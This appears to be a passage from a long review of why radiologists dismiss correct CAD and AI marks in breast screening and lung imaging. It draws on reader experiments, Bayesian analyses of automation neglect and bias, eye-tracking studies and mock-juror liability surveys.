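Radiologists learn less about the marks they reject than about the marks they accept. When a radiologist accepts a mark and recalls the woman, further tests usually show within weeks whether the mark was right. When the radiologist rejects a mark, normally no tests follow. If the mark was on a cancer, the diagnosis may come a year or more later, from another radiologist or another hospital. To learn that the software had marked the cancer, someone must then find its original output, if it still exists.

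In Plano, about 146 of the 154 extra recalls ended without a cancer diagnosis, and the radiologists could have learned of each of these outcomes quickly. They had no comparable way to learn about cancers they had wrongly dismissed. A radiologist who learns only from such results will see the harm of accepting false marks much more clearly than the harm of rejecting correct ones.

Luck also matters when successes are this rare. If the software helps once in 3,000 mammograms on average, a radiologist who has read 3,000 has a 37 percent chance of never having seen it help, and so of being unable to tell it from a useless program by experience.

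Without better evidence, radiologists may judge the software by how much it agrees with them. Nishikawa told Yeager that radiologists lose confidence when the software leaves a suspicious-looking area unmarked, even if the area is harmless. Its developers designed it to find cancer, not to mark everything that looks suspicious, so it can lose radiologists' trust by correctly leaving an area unmarked. Nishikawa suggested that centres audit their missed cancers every year, so that radiologists would see the correct marks they had dismissed.

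### Experiments with real mammograms

Researchers have varied both the number of false marks and the share of women with cancer to see how radiologists respond. Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had seven radiologists read 209 images from 120 cases under five conditions. One condition had no marks. In the other four, the software marked either 90 or 50 percent of the lesions and made either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

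The most accurate marks, with 90 percent sensitivity and 0.5 false marks per image, significantly improved the radiologists' performance. Performance fell as the marks became less accurate. False marks mattered more for masses, and missed lesions more for calcifications. When the marks were poor, the radiologists also missed more of the lesions that the software had not marked.

Half a false mark per image is the rate in Nishikawa's example, so that rate does not make the software useless in every setting. But 85 of Zheng's 120 cases were positive. If each lesion counts once, about 45 percent of the marks were right in the best condition and 10 percent in the worst. In screening with older software, about 0.2 percent of marks are right, roughly a fiftieth of Zheng's worst rate, even counting marks on cancers that the radiologist has already found.

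In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read the same mammograms when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital, where cancer still made up only about 1 percent of the mammograms. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, in which half the women had cancer.

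The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in routine work and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in routine work was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. CAD marks were available, but Evans and colleagues do not report how many of the missed cancers had a mark or how readers responded to the marks.

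Evans and colleagues attribute most such effects to a change in how much evidence readers demand before they call something cancer. False positives rose from 20 to 27 percent in the laboratory, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the readers had only lowered their threshold, the standard model of such decisions predicts a rise to about 42 percent. They may also have searched more thoroughly in the laboratory, or the gap may be due to chance. The comparison also mixes the effects of prevalence and setting, because the readers knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on the result.

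Artificially raising the apparent prevalence has not solved the problem. In a simulated screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets so that participants would expect to find more. They found more of the real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, and they got no better at telling targets from normal images. A radiologist who became more willing to accept marks would dismiss fewer cancers, but would still have trouble telling correct marks from false ones.

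People do not always discount software with a low success rate, either. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, showed untrained volunteers real mammograms, 10 percent of which had a cancer added. Messages warned of cancer on 110 of the 300 images and were right on 20 of those, or 18 percent. The volunteers relied too much on the messages and made more errors when the messages were wrong. They may have relied on them because they were far less skilled than radiologists at checking a warning against the image.

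Radiologists and software agree much more often when the disease is common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists using AI reported a clot in about 12 percent of all scans and in 84 percent of those the AI flagged. Much of that agreement was not due to the software, because the radiologists would have seen many of the clots without it.

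### When AI flags one or two examinations in a hundred

AI raises the share of correct flags most when it flags only the highest-scoring examinations. Suppose a radiologist has cleared 1,000 women, one of whom has a missed cancer. If the software flags 15 of them and has an even chance of flagging the woman with cancer, about one flag in 30 is on a missed cancer. If it has only a one-in-four chance, about one flag in 60 is. With older CAD, one mark in 2,000 was on a missed cancer.

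Before the radiologist looks, the chance that one of these flags marks a cancer is already close to the Swedish panel's 3.4 percent. The radiologist would therefore need to see something only one to two times as common at missed cancers as at false flags, instead of 70 times. In PRAIM, at least one alert in eleven was on a woman with cancer, so it would be a mistake to reject nearly all alerts like those, as was sensible with older CAD.

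The benefit disappears if the software also displays its weaker findings. The AI in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* made 69 percent fewer false marks per image than the older program, but still put at least one on half of the cancer-free examinations. A radiologist who sees all the AI's marks, without a score or other way to identify the strong ones, is in nearly the same position as with older CAD.

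Feedback also remains scarce with better software, because radiologists miss few cancers. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would miss about two, and software that flagged half of those would give them one chance a year to catch a cancer they would otherwise miss. That flag would be among about 30 a year instead of 4,000 false marks, so the radiologist could examine each flag properly and remember the result. But if they dismissed the correct flag, the mistake might still take years to be discovered.

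## How radiologists weigh a mark against their own reading

A radiologist who doubts a marked spot after looking at it has to weigh the software's mark against their own reading. With older CAD, so few marks were right that a radiologist lost little by giving them almost no weight. An AI flag that is right one time in 30 deserves more weight, and the radiologist has to judge how much.

### How the two opinions should combine

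Bayes' rule applies here too, and is easiest to use with odds. The radiologist starts with their own estimate of the odds of cancer and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the software's output is among women with cancer as among women without it. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, and the flag is 20 times as common among women with cancer. The odds become 20 to 49, a chance of 29 percent.

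That calculation wrongly treats the flag as entirely new evidence. The radiologist and the software have looked at the same image, and a cancer that is obvious to one is usually obvious to the other. In Warren and colleagues' British study, the software flagged about 7 percent of healthy women, 94 percent of the cancers found at screening and 28 percent of those found later. A flag was therefore nearly 14 times as common among cancers that readers had recognised as among healthy women, but only about four times as common among cancers they had not recognised. When a radiologist sees nothing wrong, a flag therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by something closer to four.

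Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, write the rule in a form that lets them measure departures from it:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's output (b) and their own reading (d), and uses a likelihood ratio for the AI's output that allows for what they have already seen. A reader shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger. A separate mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, is to treat the AI's output as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the reader has already seen.

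In the same model, the radiologist recalls a woman when the final odds of cancer exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. A radiologist who considers a missed cancer 30 times as bad as an unnecessary recall should recall her at odds above 1 to 30, or a chance of about 3 percent. A radiologist may therefore dismiss a correct mark because they underestimated the odds or because they set a high threshold, and an observer cannot tell which from the dismissal alone.

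### Good predictions that radiologists underused

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI program's estimated probability for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Few such findings have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

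By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy slightly.

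The average combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and also when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when they were low-confidence, and also when the radiologist had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. Just under half of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

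Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from radiologists who had read the same X-rays both with and without AI. In the best-fitting model, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own reading had a weight of 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the earlier example would treat the AI's evidence as a factor of about two instead of 20, and would put the chance of cancer at 7 percent instead of 29.

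The AI sometimes made radiologists worse because of signal dependence neglect, which means they treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who merely underweights good evidence never loses by seeing it, since they still move in the right direction, only not far enough. Suppose 20 percent of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives this patient a 30 percent chance of having one. A radiologist who takes that figure as independent evidence raises their estimate, because it is above average. But if the figure already reflects the same faint shadow the radiologist noticed, and is still only 30 percent, it may be a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where an ideal reader would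 have lowered them.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which sets its own experiment on AI recommendations beside these data, reports automation neglect in both.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study estimated the probability of fairly common abnormalities, and they recommended treatment or follow-up in 31 percent of their judgements. In breast screening, cancer is rare and the software often draws a box without giving a probability. The study measured automation neglect directly, but we can only infer that it also makes radiologists dismiss correct marks on mammograms.

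### Boxes from a colleague and boxes from software

A radiologist might give a mark less weight simply because it came from a machine. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, with radiologists in Strasbourg and mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either one of five radiologists or an AI program, Breast-SlimView, read each examination first and marked anything suspicious with the same kind of box. Four other radiologists then read all 220 examinations as second readers, and could keep, reject or add boxes. For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was human or AI, and whether to disclose which.

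The paper's counts, one for each breast that each second reader judged, show how often the second reader overturned the first:

| First reader's verdict | Second reader agreed | Second reader overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a breast with cancer | 303 | 13 (4%) |
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 (38%) |
| Marked a healthy breast | 201 | 193 (49%) |
| Left a healthy breast unmarked | 943 | 55 (6%) |

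Second readers dismissed 13 cancers in the top row, and the AI had marked all of them. If the AI gave about half of the 316 correct verdicts in that row, second readers dismissed roughly 8 percent of its correct verdicts and none of their colleagues'.

The marks themselves are a more likely cause of the 13 dismissals than distrust of the software, because seven happened when the second reader knew the source of the mark and six when the reader did not. Most of the 13 cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were hard to see, that false marks had overloaded the readers, or that the boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the right spot. They did not test any of these explanations.

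The readers were also more likely to correct the AI when it was wrong. After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.1 times as high when the AI had read first (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this difference came from rejecting the AI's false marks. This does not necessarily mean that the readers held the AI to a stricter standard. The analysis did not adjust for how obvious an error was, so the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63 percent of the AI's marks on coarse, benign calcifications, which an experienced colleague would seldom have marked, but only 21 percent of its marks on benign masses.

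Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 percent of examinations when they knew whether the first reader was AI or human, and in 13.6 percent when they did not. The abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was AI. However, the test statistic fits a comparison of all 440 readings in which the first reader's identity was disclosed with all 440 in which it was concealed. Both groups include readings with a human first reader, so part of the increase may come from knowing which kind of reader one is checking.

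This extra correction did not make up for the AI's larger number of false marks. Final accuracy was 80.8 percent when the AI read first and 85.0 percent when a radiologist read first. Distrust of AI is only one possible reason that AI-only flags led to recall less often in ScreenTrustCAD.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Radiologists who discount marks can still rely too much on the absence of a mark. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases from the software developer's collection. Thirty were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many that the software had missed. Twenty British readers saw the cases with the software's marks. They did so poorly that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks. The table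 gives the share of readings in which the reader recalled the woman.

| What the software had done | Cancers | Recalled, with marks shown | Recalled, no marks shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, the readers with CAD recalled 33 percent of the cancers in cases with no marks, and the readers without CAD recalled 54 percent.

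The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been a somewhat stricter group. But a general difference in strictness would not obviously explain why the gap was 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 points where there were no marks.

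Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed the abnormality, hesitated, and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. In the second case, they used the software to judge an abnormality, although its makers designed it only to point out places to look.

Alberdi and colleagues also remark that a missing mark may carry more information than a mark, and figures for older software support this. If a program marks 83 percent of normal mammograms and 95 percent of those with cancer, a mark barely changes the odds of cancer. The absence of any marks divides the odds by 3.4, because 17 percent of healthy women but only 5 percent of women with cancer have an unmarked mammogram. A radiologist could therefore reasonably dismiss most marks and still be reassured by an unmarked mammogram. But it would be a mistake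 to be equally reassured after noticing something suspicious. The cancers that software misses are often faint, so the absence of a mark is least informative about the kind of sign that makes a radiologist hesitate.

### Wrong ratings and wrong marks from AI

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the software suggests the rating itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

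| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggested rating was wrong. The task was different from reading with CAD marks, so this does not necessarily contradict automation neglect. A suggested rating is a complete answer that a reader torn between two neighbouring categories can accept, whereas a reader shown a box still has to decide what the spot is. The researchers had also taught the radiologists to trust the suggestions by showing them ten correct ones in a row, while a radiologist using older CAD would have seen about 20 false marks over ten mammograms.

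The most direct test with real AI marks is *Automation bias in action*, which appeared in July 2026. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers judged 60 cases alone, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that showed its marks and a score for each. The product had missed the cancer in 14 cases and made false marks in another 14.

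The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 percent when they read alone to 39 percent when they read with the AI. They recalled fewer of the healthy women with false marks when they could see the marks, which raised their specificity for these women from 21 to 39 percent.

A mark may sometimes lower a radiologist's suspicion. On one normal mammogram, the AI placed three marks, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had reported a false finding on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. They may have taken the low scores as a sign that the spots were unlikely to be cancer. If so, a low-scoring mark on a real cancer could make a radiologist less likely to recall the woman than if there were no software at all.

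However, the AI reading always came second, so the readers may have become stricter between the rounds, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity without any automation bias. The readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help to tell whether this or automation bias explains the results, but the published accounts do not give it.

The eye tracking suggests that the readers looked a little less hard when the AI had missed a cancer. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search. But a drop of a few percent seems too small to explain why the readers missed nearly half the cancers they would otherwise have detected, unless they cut back mainly on looking at the cancers themselves. They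 probably also saw some of these cancers and dismissed them.

Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used 150 mammograms, half with cancer, and found that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI support. This is compatible with the results from Taib's team because they chose a test set in which the AI missed more than a third of the cancers. The AI's harm would be much less visible in a set where it was usually right.

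### Fifty readers whose gains and losses cancelled out

Many evaluations report only whether readers did better on average. In a British trial of the ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. Their average sensitivity and specificity barely changed, which might suggest that they ignored the marks.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked every suspicious place on a diagram and rated it. The researchers left out 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both times and examined the other 45, in which an expert had identified 82 sites of cancer. They then compared how often readers judged each site suspicious with and without the software.

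| Sites of cancer | Number | Change when readers saw the software's output |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 48 | +2.0 percentage points |
| Unmarked or wrongly marked | 34 | −3.7 percentage points |
| All | 82 | −0.4 percentage points |

The first change was barely statistically significant, and the last was not. The marks helped at slightly more than half of the sites, but at the rest, their absence hurt nearly twice as much as the marks had helped. A study that measured only the average would have found that the software had no effect.

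When the software correctly marked a cancer site, the share of readings that judged the site suspicious rose by only about 2 percentage points. False marks had a larger effect, raising the share of harmless places that readers found suspicious by 4.9 percentage points.

Counting recalled women also hides some errors. In about 13.5 percent of the recalls of these 45 women, the reader had picked out a harmless place and missed the cancer. This happened 196 times with the software and 196 times without it.

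The effect also depended on the reader. According to a statistical model of the same data, marks made the less accurate readers, more than two-thirds of the 50, up to 10 percent less likely to misjudge a marked cancer of moderate difficulty. For the best 10 to 20 percent of readers, marks seemed to increase errors on these cancers. Alberdi and colleagues wonder whether these readers had seen so many false marks that they instinctively found a slightly suspicious spot less suspicious when it was marked. This conjecture rests on an exploratory analysis, but it would fit what the ten readers did with false marks in the July 2026 experiment.

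When Eugenio Alberdi presented these results in 2008, he and a radiologist in the audience disagreed about whether a mark should raise suspicion at all. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Alberdi said the software was meant to get readers to look at a feature, not to suggest that it might be cancer. The radiologist, who used CAD regularly, objected, "That is exactly what CAD is for." A reader who shares Alberdi's view will practice automation neglect intentionally, looking again at a marked spot but judging it as if the mark were not there.

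### Commitment to a first verdict

Radiologists using older CAD were usually told to read the images first and look at the marks afterwards. By then they had reached a verdict, and accepting a mark meant admitting a mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to a first judgement anchoring. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, list it among the biases that AI can influence in breast imaging. Their invented cases include a radiologist who anchors on the AI's low score and abandons a correct suspicion.

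The measurements provide little support for commitment to an initial reading as the main cause of dismissals. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' groups, radiologists judged 50 X-rays alone and then again with AI. In another, at least two weeks passed before a radiologist saw the same X-ray under different conditions. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected accuracy, and AI did not raise average accuracy in either design. The second readers in Strasbourg could see the first reader's boxes while they read, and still dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked. Neither experiment was designed to isolate commitment, and radiologists may feel more committed to a reading they have already signed off for a real patient.

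In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons whenever they revised an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS rating, they cited having overlooked a finding about as often as trusting the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. These reasons may not explain dismissals, because a radiologist who dismisses a mark keeps the original assessment.

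### Trust and the errors that readers can see

Radiologists can easily recognise a false mark on an obviously harmless spot as an error. It is harder for them to notice when the software fails to mark a cancer, because they may have missed it too. Their trust in the software is therefore likely to depend more on its false marks than on its missed cancers.

The questionnaires from the 2004 experiment support this, though only 10 of the 20 readers returned them. The software had failed to mark two-thirds of the cancers in that set, about twice the proportion it missed in the earlier trial with the same readers. Four of the ten thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Readers can evidently come to trust a program more when it marks less, even if it misses far more cancers.

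It is harder to show that lost trust makes radiologists dismiss correct marks. Among women with cancer, Warren and colleagues found more false boxes on the examinations whose flags radiologists overruled, but those examinations may also have been harder to read. Zheng's experiment varied the number of false marks. Radiologists performed worse when there were more, but the cause could have been distraction rather than lost trust. Automation neglect also does not seem to require conscious distrust. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, only 16 percent of radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13 percent thought it unlikely to help in practice, yet the radiologists as a group gave its evidence about a quarter of the proper weight.

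Radiologists may also dismiss marks because they can explain them. Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and colleagues studied in the field how screening readers explain the software's marks. Alberdi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that readers sometimes use such software to classify findings as well as to detect them. The two groups collaborated on *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005).

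Radiologists can sensibly dismiss a mark as false when they can see why the software made it, for example because they recognise a crossing blood vessel or an old calcification. But a subtle cancer can look like one of these harmless features, and the same explanation will then seem just as convincing. No experiment described here has counted how many correct marks radiologists dismiss for this reason.

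### Pressure to limit recalls

Even a radiologist who weighs the software's output perfectly will dismiss a mark on a real cancer if the resulting chance of cancer is below their threshold for recall. Screening programmes try to limit recalls because each one means anxiety and further tests for a woman who is probably healthy. If the threshold is above 2 percent, a mark that raises the chance of cancer from 0.5 to 2 percent would not lead to a recall.

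This is plausible, and it would help explain why arbitration panels turn down so many AI flags, but none of these experiments varied the pressure. The pressure also cannot be the only cause. The second readers in Strasbourg had no recall target and called nearly a fifth of healthy breasts suspicious, several times the rate at which European programmes recall women, yet they still dismissed 13 correct marks.

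### What jurors think of overruling AI

Fear of being sued should make radiologists more reluctant to dismiss a mark. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. Participants were told different things about AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if AI had found the abnormality, but less so if they also learned the AI's error rates.

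That reduction matters for CAD because a lawsuit concerns a single mark that turned out to be right. Jurors don't know how many false marks the same radiologist correctly dismissed unless someone tells them.

Blame also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's alert. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which 282 participants considered a radiologist who had overruled an AI alert for bleeding in the brain. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alert, 74.7 percent found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. These exact figures appear in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, which also gives a share of 56.3 percent when no AI was involved. Reading the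 scan twice therefore removed the extra blame for overruling a correct alert, although the radiologist had missed the same bleed.

These verdicts came from lay people judging short written cases, and the results may not apply everywhere. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some countries court-appointed experts decide such cases, not lay jurors. The experiments also measured jurors' opinions, not how radiologists respond to them.

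Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of legal caution among radiologists. Doctors who worry about ruling out a disease might let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them, for example by always reporting the higher of their own probability and the AI's. That rule fitted the data worse than a combination of automation neglect and signal dependence neglect, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a very low probability of disease.

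## Evidence from lung and colon imaging

In breast screening, cancer is rare, false marks are common, and radiologists have few ways to check a mark while reading the images. Any of these factors could lead radiologists to dismiss correct marks, and the breast studies make it hard to tell their effects apart. Lung and colon imaging have a different mix of these factors. In the lungs, radiologists look for nodules, small spots that may be early cancers. In the colon, they look for polyps, growths on the bowel lining that can turn into cancer.

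### Overlooked cancers on chest X-rays

Two American teams ran commercial software on old chest X-rays from patients whose lung cancer had gone unreported. White, Flukinger and colleagues (2009), in *Use of a Computer-aided Detection System to Detect Missed Lung Cancer*, searched the records of 3,100 lung cancer patients. They found 89 whose cancer was visible on an earlier X-ray and, in the opinion of two chest radiologists, potentially worth acting on. The software marked the cancer in 46 of the 89 (52 percent) and made 3.9 false marks per image. It made 2.4 false marks per image on X-rays from cancer-free patients of the same age and sex.

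Li, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Lung Cancers Missed on Chest Radiographs*, tested a program from the same manufacturer on 34 missed cancers. It marked 12 of them (35 percent), with 5.9 false marks per image. Li's team excluded cancers that the original radiologist had mentioned but misjudged, so most of the 34 should be oversights, which marks ought to prevent. But two reviewers thought that 8 of the 34 were so faint or nonspecific that a radiologist who examined them closely would probably have done nothing. The software marked 2 of those 8.

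Both studies tested the software alone, and White and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether a practising radiologist would have acted on the marks. Li and colleagues expected false marks to do little harm because 96 percent of them fell on normal anatomy, such as ribs crossing blood vessels. That may be too optimistic, because a mark that is easy to dismiss may still be on a cancer. The marks were also circles 5 centimetres wide, and six or seven could cover a quarter of the lungs, so a radiologist would still have to search the area inside a correct mark.

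### Six readers and 59 chances to catch a cancer

de Hoop, De Boo and colleagues (2010), in *Computer-aided Detection of Lung Cancer on Chest Radiographs*, tested readers with a later version of the software. Their X-rays came from a lung screening trial in which computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays, had found 49 cancers in 46 people. Another 65 people had no cancer. Two radiologists and four residents (radiologists in training) read each X-ray alone and then with the marks.

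The software found 30 of the 49 cancers, about as many as a radiologist did alone, but made ten times as many false marks.

| | Two radiologists | Four residents | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks on cancers the reader had missed | 12 | 47 | 59 |
| Dismissed | 11 (92%) | 36 (77%) | 47 (80%) |
| Accepted | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| False marks accepted | 12 | 42 | 54 |
| Cancers found alone, then withdrawn | 3 | 8 | 11 |

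Three of the marked cancers account for 18 of the 47 dismissals, because none of the six readers reported them with or without the software. They may have been too faint for anyone to recognise on an X-ray. Excluding these three cancers, the readers dismissed 29 of 41 correct marks, or 71 percent. The eight radiologists in Nishikawa's breast experiment dismissed the same percentage. The exact match is luck, but the two results are clearly similar in size.

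At least one of the other cancers was recognisable. Both radiologists found it unaided, but none of the four residents reported it even after seeing the software's mark.

The software influenced the readers even where it marked nothing. They withdrew 117 of their own findings because the software had not marked them. Eleven of these were cancers, nearly as many as the 12 cancers that readers gained from the software's marks. By the paper's counts, readers had found a cancer that the software missed in 37 readings, so they abandoned nearly a third of these finds.

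de Hoop and colleagues conclude that readers could not tell correct marks from false ones well enough, and the details bear this out. Readers accepted 20 percent of correct marks on cancers they had missed and roughly 3 percent of false marks, a ratio of about 6. The ratio in Nishikawa's experiment was about 17. On a four-point confidence scale, the readers gave their newly added cancers an average of 1.9 and their newly added false findings 1.8.

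Other chest X-ray studies report lower dismissal rates, but they appear to count all correct marks, including those on nodules the reader had already found. Readers dismissed 33 percent of correct marks in *Computer-aided detection of small pulmonary nodules in chest radiographs* (2011) and 17 percent in a training experiment, *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*. By that count, de Hoop's readers dismissed 47 of 180 marks, or 26 percent, which is between the two rates.

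In a Dutch study of 12 radiologists and 300 chest X-rays, adding a second reader improved sensitivity more than adding CAD did (AuntMinnieEurope, *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography*, 2012). Average sensitivity was 64 percent for one reader, 67.8 percent for one reader with CAD and 73.1 percent for two readers.

### Fifty cancers missed on lung CT

On a CT scan, ribs and vessels don't hide the lung behind them, but a scan has hundreds of images and a small nodule may appear on only a few. AuntMinnie's *CAD finds most lung cancers undetected on CT* (2016) describes a study of 50 cancers that radiologists had missed at one screening and found at a later one. Four CAD systems each marked 28 to 35 of these cancers (56 to 70 percent) on the earlier scans.

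The researchers did not test whether a radiologist would have acted on those marks. Two radiologists did accept or reject every mark, but as part of the analysis, and they settled disagreements by consensus or with a third radiologist. They rejected between 0.6 and 7.4 marks per scan, depending on the system. *Detection of "Missed" Lung Cancers using Computer-aided Detection Systems (CAD)*, a conference abstract by Liang, Tang and colleagues, reports these figures as the software's false-positive rates, so the study used the radiologists' judgement as the standard rather than testing it.

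Accepting a mark might not have led to an earlier diagnosis either. The cancers averaged 4.8 millimetres across when radiologists missed them. On Lung-RADS, a standard scale for lung screening, a solid nodule generally becomes actionable at 6 millimetres (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026, *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*). A radiologist could therefore agree that the mark was on a nodule and still leave the nodule for the next scan.

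Missed lung cancers seem to be visible on CT more often than missed breast cancers are on mammograms. Health Imaging's *Most interval lung cancers missed at NLST screening* reports on 44 people in a large American trial who developed lung cancer within a year of a negative scan. Reviewers found the cancer on the earlier scan in 40 of them (91 percent). In the breast reviews where readers knew the outcome, 39 to 59 percent of interval cancers showed any sign on the earlier mammogram. Hindsight inflates all of these figures, but a correct software mark will more often point to something a person can see on a CT scan than on a mammogram.

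### Current AI for lung nodules

Recent studies of lung AI measure how often readers disagree with it or how many more nodules they find with it, rather than how many of its correct marks they reject. The study closest to everyday practice, by Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared an AI tool's output on 650 chest CT scans with the reports of 18 chest radiologists who could see that output. The output and the reports matched completely on 104 scans (16 percent). On 340 scans, they differed about a nodule that could affect the patient's care, and in 180 of those the difference was over detection.

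Another chest radiologist reviewed the disputed scans and agreed with the original report in all but two. This is weaker support for overruling the AI than it appears, because the reviewer could see both the report and the AI's output, and the study did not follow patients to see who had cancer. If both radiologists dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked, the mark would count as the AI's error. The disputes also include nodules that the AI failed to mark, and one of the paper's examples of a missed "actionable" nodule measured only 2 millimetres.

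Reader experiments on CT show larger gains than those on chest X-rays. Singh, Gunda and colleagues combined studies of older CAD and AI in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), and found that sensitivity was 1.39 times as high with the software (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). False positives rose in four of the five studies that reported them. In three studies where readers saw the software's marks from the start, sensitivity was 64 to 72 percent without the software and 80 to 84 percent with it.

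Those ranges put a rough upper limit on the share of correct marks that readers dismissed. Even in the least favourable pairing, a rise from 72 to 80 percent, readers recovered 29 percent of the nodules they would otherwise have missed. If the marks caused the gain, readers accepted at least that share of the correct marks on such nodules, compared with 20 percent in de Hoop's experiment. But most nodules are not cancer, and accepting a mark on a nodule is easier than deciding that the nodule is dangerous. The same problem affects the three studies compared in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*. Readers called more nodules actionable with AI in all three, but nobody established whether the extra ones were malignant.

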